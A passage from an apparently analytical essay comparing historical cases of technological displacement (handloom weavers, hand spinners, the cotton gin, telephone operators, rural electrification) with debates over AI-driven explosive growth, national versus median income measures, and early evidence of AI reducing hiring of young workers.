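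If Crafts is right, British workers' pay kept up with the value of what they made, so employers did not take a growing share of income. But the goods workers made were losing value relative to the goods they needed to buy. Some of the benefit of British machinery therefore went to foreigners who bought cheap British cloth. Even so, living standards rose slowly for most workers. Crafts puts the increase in what their earnings could buy at only 11.6% between 1770 and 1820, a period when output per worker rose by just 15.9%.

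### Weavers and spinners

Average wages rose slowly, but the changes in textiles were much larger. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300. Weavers still worked on handlooms, mostly at home, and the large supply of cheap yarn made their labour valuable. By one account, a weaver could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week in the good years between 1780 and 1800.

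Acemoglu and Johnson cite a wage series in which a handloom weaver's weekly pay falls from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820 and about 6 in 1830. Consumer prices rose a little between the early 1800s and the 1820s, so real pay had more than halved by 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by about 1820. Incomes varied because merchants paid weavers by the piece. Weavers petitioning for help had reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them also described the decline.

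The number of handloom weavers in Britain rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820 and 250,000 in 1834, so a count of jobs would not have shown their losses. They kept working, for longer hours and much less money, because there was little other work in Lancashire.

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in handloom weavers' pay mainly to the power loom, but by their own figures it was probably only part of the cause before 1820. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms, and cotton factories employed only about 10,000 people in weaving. Handloom weaving was easy to learn and had attracted thousands of newcomers, many of them former spinners, so overcrowding probably also pushed down pay. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered, since Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833.

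In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main work to say that his opinion on machinery had changed considerably. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers' distress influenced him. Economists had earlier been reassured by spinning, where they believed the expanding trade had quickly absorbed anyone the machines displaced.

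That belief was wrong for most hand spinners. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article, Schneider estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of the British population. Nearly all were women, along with some children. An earlier version of the research, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, estimated that spinning employed up to 20% of women and children. In 1851 the new textile factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

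Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. The largest was a survey of parishes by a royal commission on poor relief in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, and 14% reported none. Schneider then compared the writer Arthur Young's descriptions of places around 1770 with the same places' replies in 1834. In Young's time, more than 40% of them had spinning, and only one reported a shortage of work for women. By 1834 none reported any spinning, and half had little or irregular work.

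The comparison follows the same places over time, so surveying poorer districts in the 1830s cannot explain its result. It does not measure how many women were out of work or rule out other reasons for the decline in women's farm work. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. Schneider thinks historians overlooked the episode partly because women combined spinning with other work and so left few records. Some scholars also assumed that women had left paid work by choice.

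### The cotton gin

British mills needed enormous amounts of raw cotton, and from the 1790s much of it came from the American South. Short-staple cotton grows well inland, but its seeds cling to the fibre, and removing them by hand was so slow that few planters had grown it for sale. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 removed them by machine. The US crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, according to a history of the cotton industry that Acemoglu and Johnson quote. The passage attributes a crucial part in the industry's growth to the gin and the responsiveness of American planters. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that the passage does not mention the increasing intensity of slavery or the forced migration of enslaved people across the Deep South.

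The cotton gin mechanised only the cleaning. People still planted and picked cotton by hand, so the machine raised the demand for field labour. Planters met most of that demand with enslaved people, who could not ask for higher pay or go elsewhere as free workers could have. The US census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and almost 4 million in 1860. Over that period, slaveholders and traders forced roughly a million people to move from the older slave states to the new cotton states, often separating families.

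Growing demand for labour usually protects workers from the effects of a new machine, but in the cotton states it made many people's lives worse. Acemoglu and Johnson note that in economic models where employers can use coercion, higher productivity can come with lower wages. A measure of labour displacement would not have shown this harm, which arose because people could not leave their work.

Income would also be a poor indicator. An enslaved person received little more than food, clothing and shelter both before and after the cotton gin, so her measured income might have changed little even when a trader sold her away from her children. Whether the median person was enslaved depends on which population is measured. Enslaved people were almost a fifth of the US population in 1790 and an eighth in 1860, so the median American was free. In Mississippi in 1860, they were 55% of the population,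 so ranking residents by freedom or wealth would have put an enslaved person in the middle.

It is uncertain how much of this the gin caused, because crop and census totals cannot separate its influence from that of other factors. Slavery was more than a century old in North America when Whitney built his machine, and the enslaved population was already growing. British demand for cotton was rising, and the US government was forcing Native nations off land that planters wanted. With so much money at stake, someone else would probably have built a similar machine before long. But the gin did make inland cotton profitable, so it plausibly affected how far slavery spread and how strongly planters defended it.

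### Telephone operators

The automation of American telephone exchanges provides much better evidence of cause. In 1920, operators connected most calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 2% of working women were operators, as were about 4% of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was beginning to replace them with mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. It converted one city or exchange at a time, and the timing often depended on reasons particular to its regional managers. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939.

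In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used this difference in timing to compare 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with almost 2,600 that had not. They dated each city's switch from company records and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They adjusted for population because larger cities tended to switch earlier, and they found that young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a switch.

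Tracing the women who already had the job was harder, because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had compiled online to find about 27,000 operators in the next census, ten years later. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not switched, and with other working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods.

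Operators over 25 lost the most. A decade later, those whose city had switched were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job than they would otherwise have been. For younger operators, the effect on employment was smaller and less certain. Operators of all ages who were still working were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations typically paid about 5% less. These averages include women who would soon have left the job anyway, so a woman who had planned a career at the switchboard could have lost much more.

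Young women who reached working age after the switch did not suffer the same loss, and their employment rate hardly changed from about 40%. For every 100 who had jobs, there were about 1.5 fewer operators, 0.5 more secretaries and typists, and 0.8 more restaurant workers. Most of the added secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries locally, so employers seem to have found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. Women who had never been operators also had no seniority or experience in that job to lose.

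The recovery was less complete than the employment rate implies. The youngest women more often went to work in restaurants, which paid less, and the data cannot rule out a rise or fall in wages of up to 10%. The employment estimate is also too imprecise to firmly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs, though such a fall is unlikely. In cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch, and manufacturing cities also adjusted less well. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, so nearly all the women who lost these jobs were white.

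National figures on telephone operators would have been misleading for years. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930 because the network was growing faster than AT&T could automate it. But by 1930 almost a third of the company's telephones had dials, and thousands of women in the cities that had switched to dialing had lost their jobs, even though the occupation was at its largest.

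### Electricity on farms

Many people were worse off than their neighbours because electricity had not reached them. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, compared with about one in ten farms. Power companies saw little profit in building miles of line to reach a few customers, many of whom were poor. In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had power.

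A farm family without electricity in 1935 had fallen behind the rest of the country, though the lack of electricity had not made it worse off than it was in 1915. A rule that counted only absolute losses would therefore have found none. A woman who ran a farmhouse from 1920 to 1945 might have pumped water and scrubbed clothes by hand the whole time, while her sister in town had a tap and a washing machine. Farm families fell behind partly because they were remote and partly because they were poor. Poverty also kept some farmers from buying appliances after power lines reached them.

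About half of American homes had electricity by 1925, but farms did not reach that share until just after the Second World War. The median home gets electricity when the national share passes half, so the average and the median gave the same date here. That date was about twenty years too early for farmers, who with their families made up about a quarter of the population in 1930.

### When each measure would have changed

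In the invented world of clerks and farmers, the milestone was a change of at least half. The dates below apply that threshold roughly to the four cases. For Britain, the average wage of manual workers stands in for the median because they made up more than four-fifths of the workforce.

| Case | National average | Median or typical person | Worst-affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| British industrialisation | Output per worker up by half in the late 1840s | Real wage up by half in the 1860s | Handloom weavers' real pay down by half by 1820 |
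| Cotton gin | Income rising, with no date that cotton alone explains | A free person, with no clear date | Enslaved people in the cotton trade worse off from the 1790s, though not in measured income |
| Telephone exchanges | No visible change | No visible change | Young operators' jobs down by at least half as each city switched, mostly after 1920 |
| Electricity | Half of homes connected by about 1925 | The same date | Half of farms connected in the late 1940s |

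The dates for Britain use Crafts's estimate of output and Allen's of wages. With Clark's wages, the typical worker would have crossed the threshold in the early 1840s, about twenty years earlier than with Allen's but still two decades after the weavers had crossed it in the opposite direction. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 would have been nearly 70 when output per worker reached the milestone.

### Place, age and skill

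Where people lived mattered in all four cases. Weavers were concentrated in Lancashire, where the cotton factories did not expand fast enough to take them. A telephone operator's prospects depended on which town she lived in, and some operators, especially the older ones, moved away after a switch. Farmers could have moved to a city to get electricity, but they would have had to give up the farm. Enslaved people had no legal right to move.

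Age mattered because experience often has value in only one job. A 35-year-old woman who had always worked at a switchboard had skills of little use in most other jobs, and in most cities a single company ran the exchanges. Hotels, hospitals and large firms were hiring more operators for their own switchboards, but few of the displaced women moved into those jobs. Skill is a less convincing explanation for the weavers, who could learn their trade quickly. In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about twice as much as a cotton factory worker, so moving to a factory meant an immediate pay cut. By 1820 factories paid more, but they had jobs for only a few of those who might have wanted them.

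The gains did not always reach the next generation. Parishes were still reporting a shortage of work some sixty years after the first spinning machines, so hand spinners' daughters faced the same shortage as their mothers. Schneider suggests that the loss of spinning helps explain why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. Spinners were a far larger share of the workforce than telephone operators were, and many lived in villages where no other industry was hiring women. Later generations seem to escape the loss when other employers are expanding nearby, but may not when the displaced occupation is very large.

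### Objections to the historical record

The obvious reply is that nearly everyone's descendants gained. British real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900, and Acemoglu and Johnson accept that living standards have improved greatly since the industrial revolution. Life expectancy at birth in England was about 40 years in the 1840s and is now about 80. Cheap clothing, hospitals and electric light also reached the great-grandchildren of weavers and of enslaved people, though enslaved families had to wait for emancipation and then endured decades of legal discrimination. A measure that follows families over a century would record most of these gains, but one that follows the weavers of 1806 only until they died would record very few.

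Another objection is that what happens to a group rarely has a single cause. Britain's population growth accelerated from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year over the next half-century. Crafts calculates from earlier experience that the additional people would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820. Wages rose slightly instead, so technology may have prevented a much worse outcome for the average worker. Allen's model also suggests that population growth contributed to the pause, because the pause disappears when he removes that growth. It also disappears, along with the growth in output, when he removes the faster progress in technology. Bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain also kept food expensive, although Allen considers them secondary.

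Better data would not fully solve this problem for the weavers. Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities with and without automatic exchanges because automating the exchange in Lawrence did not eliminate operators' jobs in Lowell. But cheap machine-made cloth lowered prices wherever merchants sold it, which left no unaffected group of British weavers to compare with the rest. There is strong evidence that weavers became poor, but much weaker evidence of how much of their poverty the power loom caused.

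Historians may also remember these episodes because they went badly. Schneider accepts that hand spinning was unusual in how many people it employed and how fast it changed, with output per worker rising more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Most new technologies have caused less disruption, and economists such as Joel Mokyr doubt that technology has ever caused large and lasting unemployment. Even so, Schneider and Vipond (2023) argue that the first industrial revolution may be the only precedent large enough for the changes now under way. If so, an average over many smaller technologies would be a poor guide to those changes.

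Selection can also work in the other direction. Feigenbaum and Gross chose telephone exchanges because the change was large, abrupt and easy to measure, and they found less lasting harm than in British textiles. Most economic histories left out hand spinners until recently because nobody had counted them. To estimate how often a technology badly hurts some group, researchers would need a list of technologies drawn up without knowledge of the outcomes, and records of the people who did the old work. Those records are often hardest to find for informal workers, home workers and enslaved people.

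## When is growth explosive: for the world, one country or the typical person?

Explosive growth usually means that gross world product rises by 30% a year or more. One country could grow that fast for years before the world total did, and most of that country's residents might gain little. National figures can also be misleading, because an oil discovery or a change in where companies hold their assets can push a small country's growth close to 30% or far above it.

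### Where the threshold comes from

The 30% figure comes from Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving on whether AI could bring such growth by 2100. It matches the upper end of Cotra's range. At the recent growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it would double in less than three.

The growth rate of gross world product has risen tenfold before. In the estimates Davidson used, it first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Extending this pattern gives 30% within a few decades, but the figures for the distant past are very uncertain, and income per head in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady 2% a year for about 150 years. Davidson concluded only that explosive growth is hard to rule out, and gave it a probability of more than 10% this century. Two years later, *Explosive Growth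 from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) put the odds at about even.

### Machines that can build more machines

In Davidson's account, growth sped up over thousands of years because more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas about how to produce things. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so doubling the people, the tools and the ideas more than doubles output. This loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. AI that could do people's work would restore the loop, because a society could use extra output to build machines that serve as extra workers.

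*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* gives a simple version. If machines can do everything that people can, output is

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, *A* is how many new machines one machine can build in a year, and *B* is what one person produces. Once machines do most of the work, the economy grows at roughly *sA* − *d*, where *s* is the share of output that people invest and *d* is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose a machine can build 1.6 new ones a year, people invest a quarter of output, and a tenth of the machines wear out. Growth is then 0.25 × 1.6 − 0.10, or 30%. Nobody has to invent anything further, and if research also raises *A*, growth keeps accelerating.

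Whether this is realistic depends largely on what an artificial worker costs. Using 2023 hardware prices and assuming software as efficient as the human brain, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing power to replace one worker would cost about $15,000. At that cost, their model gives 30% growth if people save at least a fifth of output, as they already do in many countries. At twice the cost, they would have to save about a third.

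Explosive growth of this kind might do little for someone who lives on wages. In the equation above, a worker's wage stays at *B* no matter how many machines there are. But if people and machines differ even slightly, each can make the other more useful, and wages rise rapidly along with output. Wages could also fall, because owners move equipment from human workers to robots or because land and natural resources become scarce.

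### The bottleneck objection

The main objection is that production requires many kinds of task, and a shortage of any one can hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". Suppose AI could do, in unlimited quantity, all the tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP. If nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

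where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes substitution hard. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by just under a fifth. The result is very sensitive to σ, however. At 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would more than triple output.

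Those are one-off gains from automating a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation keeps spreading and speeds up research. If machines improve as they have across American private business since 1950, growth in income per head rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Both simulations rest on estimates of past automation that they obtained by querying ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic".

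In other recent models, explosive growth arrives much sooner. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy in which AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Better technology speeds up further research, and higher output pays for more of it. In their simulation, growth goes to infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if task automation advances fast enough.

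Both groups accept that growth would explode if machines could replace people in every task, and they differ mainly over how quickly the last tasks will be automated. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not speed up much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* identifies a related limit on research, since more researchers help only if they can divide up the work. A million AI agronomists, for example, could not finish a year-long crop trial in a day. The piece still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually.

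AI has advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than in nursing or construction, so cognitive work will probably be automated faster than the average pace of past automation, though that pace may be a fair guide to physical work. Weak links could therefore keep world growth well below 30% for years after AI has transformed some professions. But AI could do harm sooner. Jones points out that an AI with superhuman programming skills could help someone attack the financial system long before it had much effect on growth.

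The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) raises an older objection about demand, arguing that what is produced must eventually find buyers. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, output would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse. The objection is weaker in the short run because GDP includes investment. Output could grow explosively for a time while machines mostly built other machines and people consumed little more than before.

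### One booming country in a slow world

Some bottlenecks, such as regulation, depend on where people live. Davidson argued that they would not prevent explosive growth if even one country removed them. How soon that country's boom would appear in the world figure depends on its size, because world growth is an average of countries' growth rates weighted by their shares of world output:

*g* = *s*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*g*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub>*g*<sub>n</sub>

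Suppose a country with 26% of world output and 4% of world population, roughly the position of the United States, grows by 30% a year while every other country grows by 3%. World growth in the first year is 0.26 × 30% + 0.74 × 3%, or about 10%. Weighting the two growth rates by population instead of output gives about 4%, and the median person lives in a country growing by 3%.

| Measure | Growth in the first year |
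|---|---|
| World output at market exchange rates | 10% |
| World output adjusted for differences in local prices | 7% |
| Average weighted by population | 4% |
| Country of the median person | 3% |

The second row is lower because a dollar buys more in poorer countries, and adjusting for this reduces the American share of world output to about 15%. Both world rates are correct for what they measure, but no country in the example grows at either rate, since each grows at 30% or 3%. Weighting by output gives each resident of the booming country about eight times as much influence on the world rate as a person elsewhere.

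World growth rises over time because the booming country becomes a larger part of the total. After seven years it produces 64% of world output, and world growth passes 20%. With the adjustment for local prices, reaching that point takes about ten years. World growth then approaches 30% but never reaches it, because the rest of the world grows at only 3%. By the strict definition, world growth is never explosive, even though growth in one of the largest economies is explosive from the start. That country would have to grow by about 107% in the first year to bring the world rate to 30%.

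The median person's country would still be growing at 3%, however long the boom lasted. Average income in the booming country would start at about eight times the average elsewhere and reach 43 times after seven years. In practice, other countries would probably not stay at 3%. Some would grow faster by copying the technology or selling more to the booming country, while others could lose export markets. Adoption lags have shortened in recent decades, so some catching up is likely, but persistent gaps in how much countries use new technologies suggest it would be incomplete.

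### The typical person's income

Growth in the median person's country doesn't show how its residents share the gains. Median income, the income of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by income, better reflects a typical person's experience. But it doesn't capture most changes in the incomes of people nearer the top or the bottom.

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure in 1970 that takes everyone into account and gives more weight to people with less. It starts from the equally distributed equivalent income, which is the income that would produce the same overall well-being as the actual distribution if everyone received it. For *n* people with incomes *y*<sub>i</sub>, this is

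*y*<sub>e</sub> = [ (1/*n*) Σ *y*<sub>i</sub><sup>1−ε</sup> ]<sup>1/(1−ε)</sup>

where ε is the strength of the preference for helping people with less. When ε is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. When ε is 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and an extra dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income. When ε is 2, that dollar counts four times as much. Atkinson's index of inequality is 1 − *y*<sub>e</sub>/μ, where μ is average income.

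Five residents of a hypothetical booming country have incomes of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $100,000. A year later, their incomes are $8,000, $20,000, $31,000, $41,000 and $160,000.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 40 | 52 | +30% |
| Median income | 30 | 31 | +3% |
| Equivalent income, ε = 1 | 29.9 | 31.8 | +6% |
| Equivalent income, ε = 2 | 22.9 | 21.0 | −8% |

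Average income has reached the threshold for explosive growth, but median income has barely changed. With ε at 1, the index of inequality rises from 0.25 to 0.39, so the group could reach the same well-being with 39% less income if its members shared it equally. With ε at 2, the poorest person's loss of a fifth of their income outweighs everyone else's gains, so the same year counts as a decline.

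The measure can also be applied to the whole world. If everyone in the earlier example has the average income of their country, equivalent income grows by 4.0% in the first year with ε at 1 and by 3.1% with ε at 2. The 4.0% is close to the population-weighted average because, when ε is 1, a given percentage gain counts the same for a rich person as for a poor one.

The choice of ε is a judgment about fairness, so data cannot determine the right value. Median and equivalent income are also hard to measure, because estimates usually come from household surveys, which many poor countries carry out only every few years and which tend to miss the very rich. A government that wanted to know within months whether growth had become explosive would have to rely on GDP.

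### Guyana, Equatorial Guinea and Ireland

Three small countries show how far GDP can diverge from residents' incomes. Guyana began producing offshore oil in December 2019. In the World Bank's data, its real GDP grew by about 43% in 2020, 20% in 2021, 63% in 2022, 34% in 2023 and 44% in 2024. Growth exceeded 30% in four of those five years, and output more than quintupled.

Much of the early income from Guyana's oil went to foreign companies. Under a contract signed in 2016, a group led by ExxonMobil can keep up to 75% of the oil revenue to recover its costs and splits the rest equally with the government, which also receives a 2% royalty. When the group takes the full 75%, the government gets about $14.50 of every $100 of oil. In 2020, GDP grew by 43% while the pandemic shrank the economy outside oil by about 7%. Guyanese people have since gained a good deal, and the economy outside oil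 grew by more than 10% a year from 2022 to 2024, but GDP growth greatly overstated the size and speed of those gains.

Equatorial Guinea is a more extreme case. After companies began pumping oil from a large offshore field, its real GDP grew by about 67% in 1996 and 150% in 1997, according to World Bank data. By the late 2000s, the Bank classed it as a high-income country. Yet a 2006 national survey found that about three-quarters of its people lived in poverty. The oil money had gone largely to foreign companies and the circle around the president, who had held power since 1979.

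Ireland's GDP rose by about 25% in 2015 without a new industry, mainly because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets to their Irish subsidiaries. Profits on goods made and sold elsewhere then counted as Irish output. Employment rose by only about 3%. The national statistics office later introduced a modified measure of national income that leaves out much of this activity.

AI could distort national figures in both ways. A small country could host data centres whose profits went abroad, as Guyana's oil profits did, or an AI company could move the rights to its models to a country with low taxes. Gross national income, which excludes profits owed to foreigners, would correct part of the error. It would not have helped much in Equatorial Guinea, where a small elite kept the income that stayed in the country. A national threshold therefore needs to be checked against median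 income or household surveys, and it is more reliable in a large economy, where one industry or company has less effect on the total.

### How a country could lose from AI

A country's residents can also become poorer while AI raises world output. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a small country that buys all its AI from a foreign supplier. They make four main assumptions:

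- The country has two sectors, and both sell only to the home market.
- In one sector, firms either adopt AI or do not, and those that adopt it no longer need unskilled workers.
- The displaced workers move to the other sector, where each extra worker adds less than the one before, so unskilled wages fall.
- The supplier charges firms an access fee and a further fee for use, and the money leaves the country.

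Displaced workers can lose twice in this model, first when AI arrives and their wages fall, even if AI is cheap, and again if the supplier raises its fees. Higher fees make the goods that firms produce with AI more expensive, and fewer firms can afford to enter the market, which leaves customers with less choice. A small increase does not bring the jobs back, because AI is still cheaper than the old method. In many standard models, by contrast, a higher price for machines helps the workers they replaced, because some firms go back to hiring people.

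Firms adopt AI even when the country would be better off without it. Each firm considers its own costs and ignores the fall in wages across the country and the fees that go abroad. The supplier can often raise its fees until firms barely gain from using AI. If a government caps only one fee, the supplier can raise the other.

Athey and Scott Morton express the change in the country's welfare, meaning what its income can buy, as the product of three terms:

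*W*<sub>1</sub>/*W*<sub>0</sub> = (*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>α</sup> × (*F*/(*F* + φ))<sup>α/(η−1)</sup> × (*Y*<sub>1</sub>/*Y*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>1+α/(η−1)</sup>

The subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with AI. The first term is the gain from lower unit costs, *m*, in the sector that uses AI, which receives a share α of spending. The second is the loss of variety when firms must pay the foreign access fee, φ, as well as a domestic licence fee, *F*. The third is the change in national income, *Y*. The parameter η is how readily customers switch between firms' products.

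As an invented example, let α be one half and η be 3. AI cuts unit costs by 10%, the access fee is a tenth of the licence fee, and national income falls by 5%. Lower costs alone would raise welfare by about 5%, but with the loss of variety and income, welfare falls by about 3.5% overall. The fees count as income in the supplier's country, so gross world product rises if that country gains more than the importing country loses.

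These results show what could happen and depend heavily on the assumptions. In a simpler version, where the country sells both of its goods at fixed world prices, cheaper AI always raises national income, although some workers still lose. Competition between suppliers, or free models good enough to replace paid ones, would keep fees down. Displaced workers would also do better if they could move into jobs where they were productive, such as teaching or nursing. But the main model has no exports. If AI lowered the world price of call-centre work, a country that sold such work would lose income even before it paid any fees.

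### What GDP misses

Even a country's total gains can be hard to see in GDP. In their chapter of the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Coyle and Poquiz say GDP omits free digital goods and better services because it originated in an industrial economy. If a family replaces a tutor who cost $2,000 a year with a free AI tutor, measured spending on tutoring falls by $2,000, even if the child learns more. Coyle and Poquiz recommend broader measures of welfare and real-time data.

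GDP could also leave out most of an AI boom. Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report, notes that GDP counts only final goods, which people either consume or invest. A new server farm counts as investment, but most of the energy and maintenance an AI system uses counts as an input to something else. Korinek imagines two islands, one of humans who sell oil and one of AIs who sell services. Output on the AI island almost doubles every year. Human GDP rises only modestly, because AI services are a small part of what humans buy and energy keeps getting more expensive. He considers an AI take-off alongside a stagnant human economy one of the central possibilities.

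The opposite error is also possible. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* warns that AI could become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. Sales would then rise without making people better off, so the paper treats GDP as only a partial signal of progress. GDP also doesn't measure who is in control, which is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's main objection to using it as a milestone.

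### The case for gross world product

Despite these faults, gross world product has the advantage that researchers can compare it across long periods. Statisticians in nearly every country compile GDP under a common international standard, and economic historians have extended the series back thousands of years, though the early figures are rough. Researchers can therefore compare growth from AI with growth during the industrial revolution. No similar record exists of the world's median income, let alone of equivalent income.

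The other advantage is that world growth is very unlikely to pass 30% by accident. Guyana produces about 0.02% of world output, so even 44% growth there adds only about 0.01 percentage points to world growth. Ireland's jump in 2015 added less than 0.1 percentage points. When a company moves its patents from one country to another, a fall in the first country's output should at least partly offset any rise in the second's.

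Recovery from a disaster could still produce a high growth rate, but Erdil and Besiroglu exclude this by requiring output to exceed its highest previous level by 30%. For example, world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and rose by about 6% in 2021, which left it only about 3% above its 2019 peak.

A reading of 30% would therefore be very strong evidence that something extraordinary had happened to the world economy, but a lower reading would be only weak evidence that nothing had, as the example of the booming country shows. A threshold of 10% above the previous peak would keep much of the protection against accidents, since world output has not grown by more than about 7% in any year since 1960. In the example, the world would reach that threshold in the first year of the boom.

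## When has AI displaced labour: in national totals or in the groups hit first?

By late 2026 AI had not visibly reduced total employment in the United States, France or Canada. But in several rich countries young people were finding it harder to get jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. They know even less about call centres and informal businesses in poorer countries, where AI could harm people seriously without appearing in any count of lost jobs.

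### How a total hides a loss

When one group loses jobs, the percentage fall in total employment equals the group's share of all jobs multiplied by the fraction of its jobs lost. If a group with 2% of a country's jobs loses a fifth of them, total employment falls by 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4%. In the United States, with about 160 million payroll jobs, that would be 640,000 jobs. If all those people looked for work and found none, an unemployment rate of 4.0% would rise to about 4.4%, an increase that an ordinary slowdown could also cause. If employment in the rest of the economy grew by 0.5% over the same period, total employment would rise despite the group's losses.

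The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That is low by historical standards, although hiring had stalled. The rate excludes people who have settled for worse jobs or stopped looking. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) suggests that low unemployment helps explain why AI's effects on work were barely on the federal policy agenda until that year.

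Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. The difference is a net gain of 111,000 jobs, but few laid-off graphic designers can become electricians at a building site in another state.

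The layoff count could be too high or too low. DG Trésor, the economics directorate of the French finance ministry, warns that firms sometimes blame AI for layoffs they wanted to make for other reasons. Brookings describes the same suspicion about American technology companies that had overhired. But the count also leaves out workers replaced by firms that didn't mention AI, and jobs that employers never advertised. The second omission is probably more serious, because most of the evidence so far concerns people whom firms did not hire.

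### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, following the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do. Then they compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

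Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall.

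The shortfall among young workers in the most exposed occupations had very little effect on total employment. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022, so the affected workers were less than 6% of the sample. Their shortfall comes to at most about 1.2% of the sample's original employment, spread over three and a half years.

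Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, so the 19% shortfall does not mean that a fifth of them are out of work. A graduate who fails to get a job in software and takes one in a warehouse lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in less exposed ones, and both changes increase the shortfall. Many who missed out on exposed jobs may have found others, though perhaps with lower pay or worse prospects.

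The decline came mainly from reduced hiring. After 2022, young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often, as did workers elsewhere. When AT&T automated its telephone exchanges, by contrast, the women already working as operators lost the most, while those who started work later mostly found other jobs. So far, AI seems to have harmed people looking for their first job rather than people who already had one. Those affected are hard to identify because nobody records whom a firm would otherwise have hired.

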